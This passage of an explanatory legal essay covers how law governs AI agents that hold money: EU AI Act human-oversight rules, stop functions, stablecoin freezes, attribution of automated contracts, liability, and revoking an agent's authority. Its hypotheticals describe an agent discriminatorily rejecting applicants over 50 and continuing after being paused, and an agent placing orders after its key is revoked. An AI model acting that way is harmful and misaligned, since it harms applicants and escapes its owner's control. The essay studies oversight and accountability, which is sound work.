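These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). In May, Parliament and the Council agreed a new timetable (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

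Buying brackets is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the purchasing agent. That could change if the bicycle maker also had the agent hire temporary warehouse staff, filtering the applications and paying each new worker a signing bonus through the custody contract, because filtering job applications is a listed use.

The manager notices that the agent is rejecting everyone over 50, and pauses the contract. The bonuses stop, but the language model keeps reading applications and the mail gateway keeps sending rejections. The company would have a weak argument that the pause counts as intervening in the system's operation, which Article 14 mentions separately from a stop button. Article 14's purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the risk here comes from the rejections, which the pause doesn't stop.

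A compliant stop function would have to reach the software that runs the model as well as the email and database gateways. It would also have to leave matters in a safe state. If the agent has rejected 30 applicants and not yet told 12 of them, somebody has to hold back the 12 emails and review all 30 decisions. The contract's "paused" value could trigger the whole process if every other component responded to it, but then most of the stop function would be off the blockchain.

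The argument for a pause is stronger when a system can do harm only by making payments. Even then, a pause would satisfy only part of Article 14, because it doesn't help the manager understand the system or spot its mistakes. A circuit breaker doesn't replace the manager, since Article 14 also requires that people be able to intervene.

### The duty to freeze stablecoins

Tether and Circle froze coins from the Binance theft using a power built into their tokens. Under the GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technical ability to comply with lawful orders and does comply with them. Through such an order, a court or an authorised federal agency can require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn coins, or to prevent their transfer. The order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review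 or appeal. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

An agent that pays in stablecoins therefore has a stop function that its owner does not control. If a court ordered the issuer to freeze the address of the bicycle maker's custody contract, the agent's next payment would pass the custody contract's checks and then revert, because the stablecoin's contract would block the transfer. Neither the manager nor the agent could bypass the freeze through the custody contract. If several firms kept their money in one contract and one firm's agent committed fraud, an order against the shared address would freeze every firm's deposits.

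The Act requires issuers to obey orders, but it does not give owners a quick way to get one. A freeze order is more useful for holding stolen coins while the parties dispute who owns them.

### Who answers for an automated action?

A stop function limits future losses but does not determine who pays for past ones. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it.

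Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An order that the purchasing agent places with a supplier would therefore count as the bicycle maker's order, even if no employee had approved it.

The model law also bars the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent orders 200,000 brackets from a supplier that has only ever sold the company 2,000 at a time. The supplier should probably have noticed that the order was unexpected, so it might not be able to hold the company to it. But the company would have to pay for an order of 2,000 brackets at a fifth above the going price,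 because that order would look normal to the supplier.

The custody contract applies neither rule. If it has already released the deposit for the 200,000 brackets, the law may entitle the company to its money back, but the supplier has to return it in a separate transaction.

### Losses within the permissions

The model law deals with the two sides of a sale and does not decide whether the bicycle maker can recover its loss from the company that supplied the language model, or from anyone else involved. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family whose agent plans a holiday within a 5,000-dollar budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised the spending, and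 every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

Wagman lists five parties who might bear such a loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company. No rule currently decides which of them pays. Wagman suggests deciding in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card companies did something similar when they made whichever party had not adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud.

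Under this test, who should bear the loss from the rust-prone brackets depends on what happened. If the manager never mentioned salted roads, the bicycle maker should bear it, because one more sentence in the instructions would have prevented it. If the manager asked for rust-resistant steel and the model's output did not follow the request, the provider seems the better candidate. If the supplier's agent described ordinary steel as "weatherproof", the supplier seems the better candidate. A court would need the instructions, the model's output and the emails to tell these cases apart.

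A simpler approach is strict liability, which makes whoever deploys an agent pay for any harm it does, even if they weren't careless. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this an open legal question and warn that it would discourage companies from using agents unless they also had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They would rather have the developer, deployer, platform and counterparty divide the liability by contract before the agent starts work. This suits companies with lawyers better than Wagman's family, who would probably have to accept the platform's terms.

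Strict liability may also be unfair when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The bicycle maker can cap its own agent's spending, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent. Unlike a bystander who is harmed, however, the bicycle maker chose to send an agent into that market.

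Deployers are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues cite the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that companies can no longer call an agent's misbehaviour unforeseeable, because published incidents have made this kind of harm well known, even if nobody could predict the details. In their view, a responsible director could not approve such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority.

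If courts accept that argument, ordinary negligence law may require more of the bicycle maker than either EU statute does. Neither Article 36 nor Article 14 requires it to put a spending cap or a pause switch on an agent that buys brackets. But a company that skipped these cheap precautions and then caused someone else a large loss would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

### Ending an agent's legal authority

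Suppose the manager revokes the purchasing agent's key at 14:00, but the agent can still send email and at 14:05 orders another 2,000 brackets from Supplier B. The custody contract blocks the deposit, but the bicycle maker may still have to honour the order.

Under the common law of agency, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but the principal can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard about the revocation. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man had presented his agent to a trader as authorised. The man's insanity later ended that authority, but he was still bound because the trader did not know. Supplier B, which has been taking orders from the purchasing agent for months, is in much the same position as the trader. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so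 courts would have to extend the rule to software.

Under a proposed system called AULA, one act should end both an agent's technical access and its legal authority. A registry links each agent to a responsible person or company. The agent carries a credential with an expiry time, and every participating business's software checks the credential before accepting an order. Revoking the credential also invalidates any sub-agent credentials derived from it. The system sends the revocation to the other businesses and records when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped. The parties' contract can treat the revocation message as legal notice and settle who bears any loss between those two times.

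A business that misses the message can rely on the old credential only until it expires. The period in which the owner is still exposed is therefore

$$t_{\text{exposed}}=\min(t_{\text{notice}},\,t_{\text{expiry}})-t_{\text{revoked}}$$

If the agent's credential lasts ten minutes, like the session key in the dead man's switch, Supplier B could rely on it for at most ten minutes after the revocation. The order at 14:05 might still bind the company, but an order at 14:15 would not.

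This works only between businesses that have joined the system. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would have to decide whether an entry in the registry counts as notice to anyone else. They have not yet tested the system's effect on unlawful conduct but plan to measure it in simulations.

Their design also lets contracts require a notice period, or time to fix a fault, before a revocation takes effect. Such a clause protects a customer from losing a service overnight, but if it gave the supplier two days' notice, the purchasing agent could keep placing binding orders in the meantime. The owner would need a separate right to suspend the agent immediately.

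The bicycle maker could get part of this protection without a registry. Its purchasing terms could state that an order binds the company only if the agent's key is valid in the smart account when the supplier accepts it. The account's public record would then determine whether the order at 14:05 was binding. Supplier B would have to agree to those terms and check the blockchain before cutting any steel.
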